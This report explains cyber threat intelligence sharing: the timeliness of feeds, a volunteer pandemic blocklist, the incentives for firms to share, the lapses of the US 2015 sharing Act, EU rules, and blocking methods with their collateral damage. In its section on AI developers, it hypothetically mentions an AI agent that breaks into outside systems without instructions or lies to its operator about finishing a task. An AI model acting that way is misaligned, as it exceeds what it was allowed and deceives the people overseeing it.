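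The sources also shared very little of the higher-level information that Bianco thought would cause attackers the most trouble. More than 90 percent of the records were simple indicators. Only 0.09 percent of indicators in the older version of STIX included a rule that security software could use to detect an attack. About a fifth of the records meant to name an attacker named malware or a technique instead.

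Jin and colleagues also argue that the sources share too little overall, with an average of 2,063 distinct records a day compared with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that the AV-TEST Institute, a testing laboratory, registers daily. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those programs are trivial variants of each other, blocking one control server can disable thousands of them, and the study left out closed groups and paid services. Even so, public STIX feeds almost certainly fall far short of listing every threat.

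These data, the most recent in the group, end in April 2023. If attackers have since used AI to replace their sites and files faster, L will have shrunk, and warnings shared at the same speed as before will protect fewer people.

### A blocklist made by volunteers

Studies of overlap don't measure what defenders would have done without the list, but a pandemic project gave researchers a chance to examine that. In March 2020 Joshua Saxe, of the security company Sophos, started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which anyone could join and which published a free blocklist. It soon had more than 4,000 members. Four months later, Saxe wrote in Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) that its infrastructure had protected users from attacks "millions of times". Totals like this often count refused connections, and one person's browser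 can easily produce several.

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test in *Helping hands*. For each of the 46,832 domains that appeared on the blocklist up to 1 July 2020, they checked whether an existing defence had acted before the coalition listed it. The defences they considered were suspension by the companies that sell and administer domain names, and a warning from Google Safe Browsing, which the major browsers consult.

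For 58.4 percent of the domains, an existing defence had acted before the blocklist, so the blocklist added little. For the other 41.6 percent, existing defences acted later or not at all. The coalition did much better on the threats it had been set up to find, since existing defences had been faster for only 25.1 percent of domains with names related to COVID-19. But those domains made up just 2.6 percent of the list, a smaller share than domains containing the word "whatsapp".

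The coalition's own vetting largely caused this. To limit false positives, it generally accepted a domain only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners already flagged it as malicious, so a new pandemic scam that few scanners detected would be rejected, while ordinary phishing passed easily. Only about 5 percent of the domains that members submitted through the main sharing platform reached the blocklist, and most of the list came from security companies. The coalition had thousands of members, but of the 738 people accepted onto that platform, only 47 contributed anything, and ten of them supplied 90 percent of the total.

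Because of the ten-scanner rule, 41.6 percent also seems a generous estimate of the benefit. If ten scanners had already flagged a domain, their customers probably had some protection from it. Sharing would mainly have helped people who used none of those scanners, and they may well be the people who most need a free list.

The researchers also visited a sample of 250 domains within four hours of listing and found that 71 percent were unavailable. Only 26 sites were visibly abusive, five of them related to COVID-19. Blocking a site that is already offline prevents no harm, though some of the unavailable sites may have been online but hidden from visitors who didn't look like victims.

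The nearest thing to a before-and-after test came from Quad9, a free DNS resolver that refuses to look up malicious domains and already drew on at least 18 sources of intelligence. Until early May 2020, Quad9 blocked as little as 30 percent of the coalition's list at times. On 6 May it apparently began using the list, and it blocked almost all of it from then on. This is direct evidence that sharing changed what a working service blocked, which comparisons between feeds can't provide. Bouwman and colleagues could not tell how many Quad9 users would otherwise have reached a live malicious page.

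### What customers check, and what they could check

Organisations that buy threat intelligence could measure its effect on their own networks, but few seem to try. In their 2020 study of expensive feeds, Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Almost all used it to detect attacks, but they judged it mainly by how it affected their analysts' time. They liked small, selective feeds that raised few false alarms. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one paid source had "negative value" because analysts had to investigate its alarms, most of which were false.

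Missed attacks worried them much less than false alarms. This is understandable, since a false alarm takes up staff time, while a missing entry goes unnoticed unless an attacker gets in. But it leaves vendors with little commercial reason to improve their coverage. It also means that a subscription can be worth its price without preventing more attacks, if it helps analysts handle existing alerts faster or helps managers understand which groups are likely to target them.

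While dealing with an advanced attacker, one bank's intelligence team separately asked four vendors what they knew about the group and compared the answers with its own observations. One vendor had nothing, one was completely wrong, and two were right. The team repeated the exercise a few times and signed up with those two. The test covers only a handful of cases, but unlike a count of indicators, it compares a vendor's information with a real attack on the customer.

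Li and colleagues suggest a more systematic version, in which a company would record all the traffic entering and leaving its network, identify its own security incidents by other means, and then check which of them a feed would have flagged. If the company also knew when each entry appeared in the feed, it could work out how many of those attacks it could have stopped. The result would apply to only one company and would not count attacks that the feed's entries had already deterred or blocked.

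A filtering service could test whether a new feed reduces harm by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of its customers a month before the rest, then comparing how many accounts attackers take over in each half. Serious break-ins are rare, so the experiment would need a very large number of customers, but a service on the scale of Quad9 or Britain's Share and Defend might have enough.

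## Why do organisations hold back, and what does the law protect?

Most people who joined the pandemic coalition's sharing platform never contributed anything. Some probably had nothing to offer, but a firm with a useful warning also has reasons to keep it to itself. The simplest is that sharing takes work and mostly benefits others.

### Two firms with something to share

Suppose the furniture maker and the lamp manufacturer each discover one phishing domain a month. The sender loses 2 by checking a domain, writing it up and sending it, and the recipient gains 5 from the warning. The table gives each firm's net gain, with the furniture maker's first.

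| | Lamp manufacturer shares | Lamp manufacturer keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Furniture maker shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Furniture maker keeps quiet** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each firm gains 3 if both share. But the furniture maker does better by keeping quiet, whatever the lamp manufacturer does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the lamp manufacturer shares, and 0 instead of −2 if the lamp manufacturer doesn't. The lamp manufacturer faces the same choice, so if each firm looks only to its own interest, neither shares and both get nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

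In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, of the University of Maryland, analysed a version in which firms also choose how much to spend on security. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so everyone could gain. But without an incentive to share, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' security spending, and firms invest too little.

The result changes if the firms expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each shares for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other ever holds back. A firm that holds back gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps sharing gains 3 every month. If p is the chance that the relationship lasts another month, sharing is worth 3 / (1 − p) in total, which is at least 5 when p is 0.4 or more. For any cost c and benefit b, the condition is

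`p ≥ c / b`

Two security teams that have worked together for years should easily exceed the 40 percent threshold. But the calculation assumes that each team can tell when the other is withholding intelligence, and a firm that sends nothing may have found nothing. The problem is worse in large groups, because nobody notices one silent member among hundreds, and the others can't punish it by withholding their own intelligence without hurting the rest of the group.

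Membership rules help with this. An ISAC can charge a fee, expel members who leak, or reserve its best data for those who contribute. But strict reciprocity could shut out a small town that has no sensors and little to offer, though it may need the warnings most. Payment can also help. If the recipient pays the sender an amount between 2 and 5, both gain from a single exchange. Commercial vendors work roughly this way, but selling the data also gives them a reason to forbid customers to pass it on.

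The law mostly affects c, the cost of sharing. If legal protection halved that cost from 2 to 1, a firm would need only a 20 percent chance of dealing with the other firm again, rather than 40 percent, for sharing to be worthwhile. A firm that expected never to deal with the other again would still do better by keeping quiet.

### Lawsuits, regulators and lost sources

The furniture maker's analyst may need only an hour to write her warning, but the company's lawyers will consider the risks of sharing it. An employee could sue over personal data in the warning. A regulator who learns of the stolen passwords could open an investigation, and if the firm tells a government agency, a journalist could request the records. Customers who hear about the stolen passwords may also stop trusting the firm with their card details.

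Organisations also hold back for reasons that have little to do with the law. A researcher who reads a criminal group's private forum may lose access if a warning includes something that only members could have known. A warning can also tip off the attacker, who then moves to another domain. These risks are probably greatest for the most valuable intelligence, so removing legal risk would mainly increase the sharing of routine indicators.

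### What the 2015 Act covers

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) to reduce the legal risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may monitor its own systems, or another organisation's with written consent, and may share what it finds with other companies or the federal government. These permissions apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". CNA pointed out that some defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

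The Act covers only two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, malicious reconnaissance or a method of defeating a security control. The domain payroll-verify.example should qualify, since the page existed to steal passwords. The furniture maker's sales figures would not, even if it sent them in the same email.

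The sharer must act for a cybersecurity purpose, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls a broad category in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It must also keep the indicators secure and remove any information that it knows to be about a specific person and not directly related to the threat. The analyst would have to delete the names of the employees who visited the fake page, but she could keep the address the email came from, even if it contained somebody's name. Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the bill, but recent inspector general reviews have found no cases of participants sharing personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

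A company that meets the conditions gets several protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that complies with the Act. When a company shares with the federal government, it generally has this protection only if it uses a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, which accepts emails, web forms and automated submissions. Follow-up conversations and a company's dealings with its own regulator are exempt from this requirement, but a company that phones an FBI agent may not get the same protection. The provision does not mention blocking, so it does not clearly protect a firm that cuts off an innocent website.

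The Act also limits what officials can do with the information. They must withhold it from public-records requests, and a company that shares it keeps its trade-secret protection and any legal privilege. Agencies may use it for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm, to protect children, and to prosecute a short list of crimes such as identity theft and espionage. Regulators may not use it to punish a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. Companies must still file any reports that other laws require.

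Rivals may exchange threat indicators and help each other investigate or stop an attack without breaking antitrust law. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing or dividing up a market, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary.

These protections make sharing less risky but don't address free-riding. The Act doesn't require companies to share, warn anyone or act on a warning, and it doesn't entitle those that share to receive anything in return. Federal agencies can't make sharing a condition of a grant or contract. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead require some organisations, such as security firms or cloud providers, to take part. That would address free-riding directly, but companies that share only because they must may send only the minimum.

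A law Congress passed in 2022 requires some infrastructure companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments to CISA, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The rule has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

### Two lapses and another deadline

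Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025 without a renewal. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when an extension restored them until late January 2026. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February, when a second extension restored them until 30 September. A stopgap funding bill in September then moved the expiry to 11 December 2026.

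Few people in Washington openly oppose the Act. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal without changes, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Industry groups want one too. In July they wrote that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections, Federal News Network reported.

The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to how the agency CISA tried to influence moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating the agency with the Act, which has the same abbreviation,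 according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul's amendment would address a real dispute about government power, but the Act's main provisions concern attacks on computer systems and have little to do with social media posts.

Supporters have tried to get around Paul by renewing the Act through the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep it, according to MeriTalk (2026). The Senate had failed to open debate on its version a week before the House vote, for reasons unrelated to the Act, including Democratic objections to the war with Iran.

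As of 5 December the outcome was still undecided. Two days earlier, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had started the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that would contain stopgap funding and possibly the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune hoped to publish the text that weekend and hold votes the following week. If section 1706 is dropped, another short extension is the obvious fallback, since earlier stopgaps extended the Act. The White House budget office is preparing for a stopgap that would run to 31 March (Akin, 2026, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*).

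A long-term renewal should be easier after January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's incoming chair according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), co-sponsored Peters's original bill for a ten-year extension. Paul could still slow a bill, but he would no longer decide what the committee considers.

### What changed when the protections lapsed

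The Act's six-week lapse in 2025 was a rough test of how much companies rely on it. Sharing remained legal, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025), but the Act's special protections no longer covered anything new that companies shared.

About a month into the lapse, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that sharing was "holding steady". Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the effect appeared limited. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence with each other. A year after the original expiry, he told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

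The two-firm arithmetic would predict this pattern. If losing legal protection raises the cost of sharing from 2 to 3, a firm needs a 60 percent chance of future dealings before it will share, up from 40 percent. Old partners are still far above that, but a newcomer who isn't sure the group will last might stay out.

The evidence is limited, however. Nobody quoted here gave figures, and Andersen was arguing for a renewal but also had reason to reassure people about the agency. Traffic on CISA's automated exchange would not settle the matter either, because one private platform supplied most of its indicators in 2024. Six weeks is also a short time, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections soon.

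The lapse could have delayed sharing without reducing the total amount shared. A former CISA official told MeriTalk, in *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo, Experts Warn*, that people with new indicators would have to talk to their lawyers before sharing them. If legal review delayed a warning about the 20-hour phishing site discussed earlier by four hours, the share of victims the warning could spare would fall by up to 20 percentage points.

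GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, concluded that policies under the Act had helped sharing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, goes further, crediting the Act with "demonstrably" stronger US defences. The Act's quiet lapse makes CNAS's claim harder to accept, at least for firms that already knew each other. The Act may well have been most useful in its early years, when companies had to persuade their lawyers to allow any sharing at all.

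Funding may now matter as much as legal protection. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and blamed cuts to staff and budgets.

### Sharing under EU law

In the EU, a company that wants to share an indicator first has to check whether the indicator is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, which can include an internet address. In Breyer v Germany (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an address that changes between connections is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has a legal way to have the visitor identified through their internet provider. This matters in practice because many addresses on blocklists belong to households whose routers attackers have hijacked.

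The GDPR still allows companies to share these addresses if they have a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that the affected person's rights do not outweigh. The regulation's introductory text lists network security as such an interest, as long as the data use is strictly necessary and proportionate. A Portuguese hospital could therefore tell other hospitals which address had attacked it, but it would struggle to justify sending them a log of everyone who had visited its website that day. The hospital would have to consider not only whether the personal information related directly to the threat, as under the 2015 Act, but also the interests of the person behind the address and how long to keep the data. File hashes seldom raise these questions.

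Article 29 of NIS2, the directive behind the EU's network of response teams, requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, indicators and attackers' techniques. Companies that the directive covers must tell their national authority when they join or leave a sharing arrangement.

Article 29 of NIS2 clearly permits companies to share but protects them much less than the 2015 Act does, with no general immunity from lawsuits and no exemption from competition law. However, under NIS2, reporting an incident to the authorities doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. European companies also don't face the risk every few months that the rules will lapse, though each country writes the directive into its own law and the details vary.

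### Do the protections reach AI developers?

An AI developer that bans an account may hold the user's name and payment details, their prompts, and a record of what an agent did for them. Whether the 2015 Act protects the developer when it shares this material depends largely on what the user was trying to do.

The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Using a model to break into a hospital's network clearly fits this definition. Prompts that reveal the method could count as threat indicators, and the developer could probably share the attacker's name with them because it relates directly to the threat. Asking a model for help with a biological weapon isn't an attack on a computer system, so the law probably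 wouldn't protect a developer that warned its competitors about the request.

An AI agent that breaks into outside systems without instructions also seems to fit the Act's definition, which depends on the action and its possible effects and does not require a human attacker. A lawyer might still argue that an "effort" implies somebody trying. The Act probably doesn't apply if an agent only lies to its operator about whether it finished a task, even if other developers might want to know.

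Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's, is a harder case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the 2020 definition excludes any action that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A developer could argue that the copying also threatens the confidentiality of its model, or that business customers aren't consumers. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that the Act would benefit from an update to include distillation attacks.

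Experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a November 2026 report that uncertainty about liability is a key reason organisations are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times. The report, *AI and Cybersecurity*, lists better sharing of threat information among its policy options.

AI developers also have to consider antitrust law, because the companies with the most useful evidence are direct competitors. In 2023 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, saying this would reduce legal uncertainty. The risk seems modest for ordinary threat intelligence. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the Act existed, that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details about attacks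 are very different from prices.

An agreement to refuse the same customer is riskier, because the Act's antitrust exemption expressly excludes boycotts, price-fixing and exchanges of customer lists. Suppose three developers exchange the names of accounts they suspect of distillation, including some that belong to a rival AI company, and all three close them in the same week. The developers would say each had acted on good evidence, but the rival would say its competitors had agreed to shut it out. The developers would be in a stronger position if they had exchanged only the evidence and each had decided separately what to do.

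Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. That would probably help a bank that defends itself with AI tools more than a developer unsure whether it may share a user's prompts. CNA reported in November that the White House's AI task force is also working on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Daniel would rather Congress renew the Act in its current form for a medium term, to give itself time to rewrite the definitions for AI. A renewal through 2035 would give companies more certainty but leave Congress with no deadline for that rewrite.

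## How is a malicious actor blocked, and what do mistakes cost?

The lamp manufacturer blocked payroll-verify.example at its DNS resolver, but a warning can also stop the attacker in other places. A mail filter can reject the attacker's email, the victim's browser may warn about the page, and the networks between the victim and the server can drop the traffic.

### Mail, files and browsers

Whoever runs a mail server decides which blocklists it checks before accepting a message. Many of these lists work through DNS. To check a sender at 192.0.2.25, the server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's own domain, and looks up `25.2.0.192.blocklist.example`. If that name doesn't exist, the address is not on the list. If the lookup returns an address starting with 127, the sender's address is listed, and the last number returned can indicate why. For example, Spamhaus uses 127.0.0.9 for addresses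 that also appear on DROP, its list for firewalls and routers. Attackers get past these checks by sending from hacked accounts at ordinary companies, because few recipients can refuse all mail from those companies without losing messages they need.

File filters run on mail servers or on people's computers, and the security vendor supplies most of the rules. The simplest filters compare a file's hash with the hashes of known malware. Changing one bit of the file is enough to evade them, so most products also look for code or behaviour shared by a whole family of malware, which produces more false positives. Neither kind of filter would have stopped the payroll email, because it contained a link and no malicious file.

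Browser makers control the warnings that people see before a dangerous page loads. Google's Safe Browsing protects more than 5 billion devices and shows over 3 million warnings a day, according to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*. Chrome's standard protection used to rely on a list stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) wrote in its security blog that by March 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Many therefore appeared and disappeared between updates.

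Suppose Google had listed a site that lasted 10 minutes as soon as it appeared, and victims arrived evenly over that time. If devices update their lists every 30 minutes, a device has a one-in-three chance of updating while the site is up, and those that do update will do so halfway through on average. The list would protect about 17 percent of victims, or 8 percent with hourly updates. Chrome now checks sites against Google's servers in real time, which removes this delay but not the time Google needs to discover the site. Attackers try to delay discovery by showing a harmless page to visitors that look like automated scanners.

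### Protective DNS

A resolver that refuses to look up dangerous domains provides what the security industry calls protective DNS. A company can run one itself or use an outside service. Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend protective DNS wherever it is technically feasible. One common method is a response policy zone, a set of rules in the same format as ordinary DNS data. The rule for the payroll domain could be:

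`payroll-verify.example CNAME .`

The dot makes the resolver reply that the domain doesn't exist. A resolver can subscribe to a vendor's zone and copy new rules automatically, so a block can reach a whole company within minutes. It covers every device that uses the resolver, including cameras and factory machines that can't run security software. The resolver's log also shows which device looked up the domain, which may be the first sign that the device is infected.

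The resolver could instead redirect the user to a page explaining the block, or not reply at all. *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a presentation on work by the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, describes problems that arise when users don't understand a block. Redirection can trigger a certificate warning in the browser, and people who get used to ignoring these warnings may ignore a real one. Users may also mistake a block for an outage and waste time trying to fix it. The committee recommends that resolvers send an error code indicating that they have blocked the domain.

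People can get around protective DNS by using a virtual private network or switching to another resolver. About 21 percent of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, according to Aaron, though some of these, such as Quad9, block malicious domains too. NSA and CISA's *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021) advises organisations to limit the use of other resolvers, for example with firewall rules. This is practical in an office but much harder on employees' home networks. Malware can also avoid DNS by connecting directly to an internet address.

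An attacker can also register another domain. ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026) reports 100.8 million newly observed domains in 2025, about a quarter of them malicious or suspicious. A resolver could block every new domain for its first few days, but on those figures it would block about three harmless domains for every malicious or suspicious one. Most new domains have few visitors, so a company might accept those mistakes, but a public resolver probably couldn't.

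### Firewalls and routes

A firewall can drop all traffic to or from the addresses on a list chosen by the network's owner. This also stops malware that never uses DNS. Attackers respond by renting new addresses or moving to a cloud company whose addresses many legitimate services also use.

*Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) measured this trade-off for a censor trying to block Snowflake, which helps people in censored countries reach the open internet through volunteers' computers. It found that a censor could cut off more than half of those computers by blocking the 5 percent of networks where they were most common. This would also block about 3.5 percent of the million most popular domains, but none of the top 100. The damage rose abruptly once the blocklist included major cloud networks such as Amazon's. Most of the volunteers'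 computers were on the networks of internet providers, which host few popular websites. But a shop that blocked those providers would shut out many of its own customers, a harm that the study's count of domains doesn't include.

Spamhaus's DROP (Don't Route Or Peer) list avoids much of this damage by including only whole ranges of addresses that professional spammers or criminals have hijacked or leased. Spamhaus leaves out any range that a legitimate network received and then reassigned to a customer, even if the customer is a confirmed spammer. It provides the list for free and re-evaluates the entries daily. Companies can use DROP in their firewalls, but Spamhaus particularly recommends it to backbone networks, which carry traffic for many others.

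Few networks seem to have followed that advice. *Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) studied 712 address ranges that were added to the DROP list between June 2019 and March 2022. Among the networks that supplied complete routing data to a public archive, only three appeared to filter out ranges on the list, and one of those confirmed that it did.

Being on the list may still have hurt attackers. About 19 percent of the ranges disappeared from the internet's routing system within 30 days of listing, including 70.7 percent of the hijacked ones. Most ranges that criminals had obtained legitimately stayed. Oliver and colleagues note that they can't prove the listing caused the withdrawals. Hijackers often use a range briefly and move on, so some of the ranges would probably have disappeared anyway.

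Hijacking is possible because networks announce to their neighbours which address ranges they can reach, and the neighbours often accept these announcements without proof. A network that uses route filtering refuses announcements it has reason to distrust. The main tool is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), through which the holder of a range publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. This works only if the holder publishes a record and other networks check it. In March 2022, only about 35 percent of routed ranges had valid announcements under RPKI.

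RPKI checks a route's claimed origin but not its path, so an attacker can forge an announcement that appears to start at the authorised network. Oliver and colleagues found one hijacked range on DROP that passed the check this way. RPKI also doesn't stop criminals who lease their addresses legitimately. Still, owners had added signed records for 42.5 percent of the ranges they got removed from DROP, compared with 22.3 percent for ranges that had never been on it. Being listed may have prompted some owners to add this protection.

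### Sinkholes and certificates

Besides counting infected machines, a sinkhole can cut a botnet off from the people who control it. A company can do this on its own network by having its resolver direct traffic for the botnet's domain to a harmless server. Doing it for everyone requires the company that sells or administers the domain to transfer it to a defender, sometimes under a court order. The infected machines then connect to the defender's server and receive no commands.

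However, the malware is still on those machines, so if the defender lets the domain lapse, a criminal could register it and take control of every machine that still connects. Some malware also generates new domain names every day so that it can survive the loss of a domain. In 2009, a variant of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com and country codes. The attackers needed control of only one of these names, so defenders had to get registries around the world to register or block them in advance.

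Certificate authorities issue the certificates that let a browser open an encrypted connection without a warning, and they can also revoke the one for payroll-verify.example. This is usually a weak block because some browsers don't check promptly for revocation, and the attacker can get a free certificate for a new domain in minutes.

Revocation is more useful against malware signed with a stolen certificate, because the attacker then needs another trusted certificate, which is much harder to get than another domain. Operating systems are more likely to trust a program signed by a known developer. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, used certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Revoking a signing certificate can also invalidate the developer's own programs, unless the authority dates the revocation so that earlier genuine releases stay valid.

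### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a company's network makes 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its blocklist catches 80 percent of the malicious connections and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. That produces 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

`80 / (80 + 1,000) ≈ 7%`

Only about 7 percent of the alarms are right. The list seems accurate, but harmless connections outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a tiny error rate produces more alarms than the attacks do. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Lowering the error rate helps a great deal:

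| Harmless connections wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | About 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 80 | About 10 | 89% |

Catching more attacks helps much less than lowering the error rate. If the original list caught all 100 malicious connections, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 7 to 9 percent. The security teams that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed preferred small, selective feeds, and these figures support that preference. If each alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, the original list creates 180 hours of work a day, enough for more than 22 people on eight-hour shifts. A tenfold lower error rate would reduce that to 30 hours.

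If the list blocks connections automatically, nobody has to check the alarms, but 1,000 harmless connections fail every day. At that error rate, blocking is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a malicious connection is more than about 12 times the harm of blocking a harmless one. A connection to a ransomware gang's server easily meets that threshold, but an unwanted advertisement might not. If the error rate were ten times lower, the threshold would fall to about 1.25 times.

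False positives are also rarely spread evenly. One wrong entry for a popular file-sharing site could cause all 1,000, and deleting it would fix the problem in a minute. A wrong entry for a small hotel's website might block only one connection a day at this company, where nobody would notice, but the hotel could lose bookings from every company using the same list.

### One address, many users

Many households, offices and mobile customers share an internet address with strangers, or receive one that somebody else used the day before. If one user's computer sends spam, blocking the address affects the others too. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined how often this happened on 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020.

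They used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, to look for shared addresses. If two BitTorrent users with different identifiers replied from one address at the same time, at least two people were probably sharing it. To find addresses that passed from one user to another, they searched 16 months of logs from small measuring devices in homes and offices for places where a device's address changed about once a day.

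About 60 percent of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and 53 percent at least one that was reassigned daily. Ramanathan and colleagues found 29,700 shared addresses and 22,700 reassigned ones among the 2.2 million on the lists. An entry could affect as many as 78 people for as long as 44 days, but for 68.5 percent of the shared addresses they detected only two users. Shared addresses stayed on a list for ten days on average, and reassigned ones for three.

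However, these figures are probably too low. The method missed everyone who didn't use BitTorrent. A mobile provider may put hundreds of customers behind one address, and if only two use BitTorrent, the study would count two. The second collection period also lasted only 44 days, so no entry could have appeared to last longer.

Network managers often block listed addresses even though they know the lists can be inaccurate. Of the 65 who answered a survey by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59 percent used blocklists to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about address reuse, and 76 percent of those thought that changing addresses made the lists less accurate. For spam, the researchers suggest a milder response called greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender tries again later. Normal mail servers retry automatically, but much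 spam software doesn't. The researchers would still block every listed address during an attack that floods a website with traffic, because the site might otherwise go down for everyone.

Websites also share addresses, though blocking one usually does less damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that fewer than 10 percent of the blocklisted addresses it examined hosted more than 100 domains, and concluded that the collateral damage was minimal. But that small share includes the addresses where blocking can do the most damage. Cloudflare, whose business depends on putting many customers behind the same addresses, compares some orders to block an address to a search warrant that covers a whole street address, whether it is a house or a high-rise.

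### Italy's Piracy Shield

Under a 2023 Italian law, copyright holders can report IP addresses and domains used for illegal streaming, mainly of football, through a platform called Piracy Shield. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the regulator, AGCOM, checks the reports first.

In February 2024, soon after it started, the platform blocked a Cloudflare address, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, a copyright holder reported a Google domain that supports Google Drive and YouTube, and the platform blocked both services in Italy for several hours.

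AGCOM doesn't publish the full blocklist. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025), in *90th Minute*, found what appeared to be a leaked copy and checked it against two websites that show whether an address is blocked. It contained 10,918 addresses, and 98.6 percent of them were still blocked in June 2025. The researchers then used DNS records to find other sites that depended on the blocked addresses or domains, and looked at the home pages of those still online. They identified 510 sites unrelated to streaming, including those of hotels, restaurants, a car mechanic and a nunnery. Some were completely unreachable from Italy, while others had lost only part of their supporting infrastructure, such as one of their DNS servers.

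Blocks on 131 addresses, about 1 percent of the list, caused 508 of the 510 cases. AGCOM could cite this as evidence that most blocks do little harm. The true number of cases is probably higher, though, because the researchers couldn't classify another 804 sites and didn't count damage to private services such as company databases. They also found another 665 unrelated sites that the blocks had affected earlier.

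Affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average, while the typical shared address in Ramanathan and colleagues' study spent ten days on a list. The two studies measured different things, but old blocks did much of the damage in Italy. Hosting companies reassign their addresses, so a new customer can inherit a block meant for a previous one. One Portuguese hosting company noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it got a replacement address without ever learning about the block. The platform also blocked a Google address that Telecom Italia was using to tell people that a site was blocked.

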